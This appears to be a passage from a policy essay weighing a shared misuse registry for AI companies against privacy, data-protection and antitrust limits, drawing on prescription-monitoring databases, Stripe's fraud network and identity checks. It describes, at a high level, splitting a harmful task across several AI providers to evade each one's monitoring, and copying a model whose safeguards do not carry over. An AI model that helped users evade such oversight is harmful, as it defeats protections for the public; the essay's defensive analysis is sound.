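
American states keep separate prescription databases. When a prescriber looks up a patient, an exchange system passes the query to other participating states, and each answers from its own records under its own rules. AI companies could also keep their own data and answer each other's queries. But their records often have no reliable detail in common, such as the name and date of birth that states can use to match patients.

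The companies currently share information mainly about operations they have already caught. Anthropic's September report, for example, lists internet domains, a network address and app names linked to the fraudulent dating apps. Anthropic also gave further details to Apple and Google, and notified the AI companies whose models the operators had used for other parts of the work. Such sharing can help another company find the same operation, but it can't reveal a campaign that looks harmless to every company involved.

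Stripe is the nearest thing to a shared registry. When it evaluates a new account at one business, it draws on signs of earlier abuse across its network, including device details, network addresses and email domains. Stripe says that one in six registrations at AI companies come from bad actors it already knows. One customer, the voice-software company ElevenLabs, used the system to block 2,000 users a day from abusing its free tier. But Stripe looks for people who avoid paying and does not see what they ask the AI. Its system is not designed to catch someone who splits a harmful task among three AI companies and pays each one properly.

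A registry for misuse could hold more or less information, and a fuller one would catch more at a greater cost to privacy.

| What companies share | What it could reveal | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Technical traces of known operations | The same operation at another company | Little about ordinary customers |
| People they have banned | Someone moving on after a ban | Accusations, including false ones |
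| Who has an account | An actor with accounts at several companies | Every company's customer list |
| What kinds of help each person received | A campaign split between companies | Sensitive interests of every customer |

Only the last option resembles a PDMP, because the others don't show whether one person has collected A, B and C. It would also be the hardest to justify legally. State laws created the PDMPs and specify who may search them, but no comparable law creates a registry for AI companies. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis to share personal data. Preventing fraud can provide one, but only for data that is strictly necessary, and it would be difficult to argue that the histories of millions of people under no suspicion are.

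Competition law also treats these options differently. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Competitors that exchange customer lists, or agree on which customers to refuse, are much more likely to break the law. A neutral body could hold the registry and return only a warning, so that companies didn't learn who their rivals' customers were.

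Sharing bans would also spread mistakes. If other companies had automatically copied the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed, those users might have had to appeal to every company separately.

### The privacy case and the replies to it

An AI registry would contain much more personal information than a prescription database. People ask AI systems about their illnesses, legal troubles and political views, and they paste in documents belonging to others. According to Anthropic, customer requests that Chinese developers had passed to Claude without telling the customers included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, and one engineer had disclosed working login details for several large Chinese companies. A registry of full requests would be an attractive target for thieves and for governments looking for dissidents.

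The identity checks raise objections even without a registry. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect a facial geometry template, a set of measurements taken from a selfie. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, notes that this may count as biometric information under state privacy laws. If the template is stolen, the user can't change their face the way they could change a password. Users have also criticised Persona's data retention policies. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs or photocopies, so someone without the physical document can't pass.

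Defenders of the identity checks can reply that the checks affect few people and that Anthropic limits how the data is used. Anthropic says it does not train models on identity data or share it for marketing, and that its contracts restrict what Persona and other partners can do with it. These commitments offer real protection, but they depend on the companies keeping them, and Anthropic would still have to hand over data in response to a valid legal demand.

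A better reply is that a registry does not need to hold full requests or names. Companies could share coded identifiers and broad categories of high-risk help, and delete them after a fixed period. The coding has to be strong. If companies scrambled phone numbers with a public formula, anyone could scramble every possible number and look for a match. Even a well-coded record showing that somebody had asked for help with dangerous viruses could harm an innocent scientist if it leaked, or if police treated it as an accusation.

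The US Supreme Court upheld New York's file of patients' names and prescriptions in *Whalen v. Roe*, so a government may sometimes record sensitive facts about innocent people to prevent harm. But the file covered only a short list of dangerous drugs. A registry limited to a few kinds of help that could contribute to mass casualties would be much closer to that precedent than one covering everything people ask. The narrower registry would miss campaigns made up of more ordinary requests.

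### Models on a user's own hardware

Anyone can download some AI models and run them on their own computer. No company receives the requests, so no account check or registry applies. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, by Brown and colleagues, assumes that an actor already has such a model and needs a stronger, guarded one only for tasks the downloaded model cannot do.

A registry is therefore useful against projects that still need a hosted model, and these will become fewer as downloadable models improve. Unauthorised copying, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's answers, speeds this up. Anthropic reports that the copy can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over.

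Strict checks could also push some people to run models on their own hardware, much as restrictions on prescription opioids pushed some patients towards heroin. No published data show how often people switch to local models for this reason. Some of those who switched would only want privacy, and the company would no longer see their requests or those of anyone who switched while planning harm.
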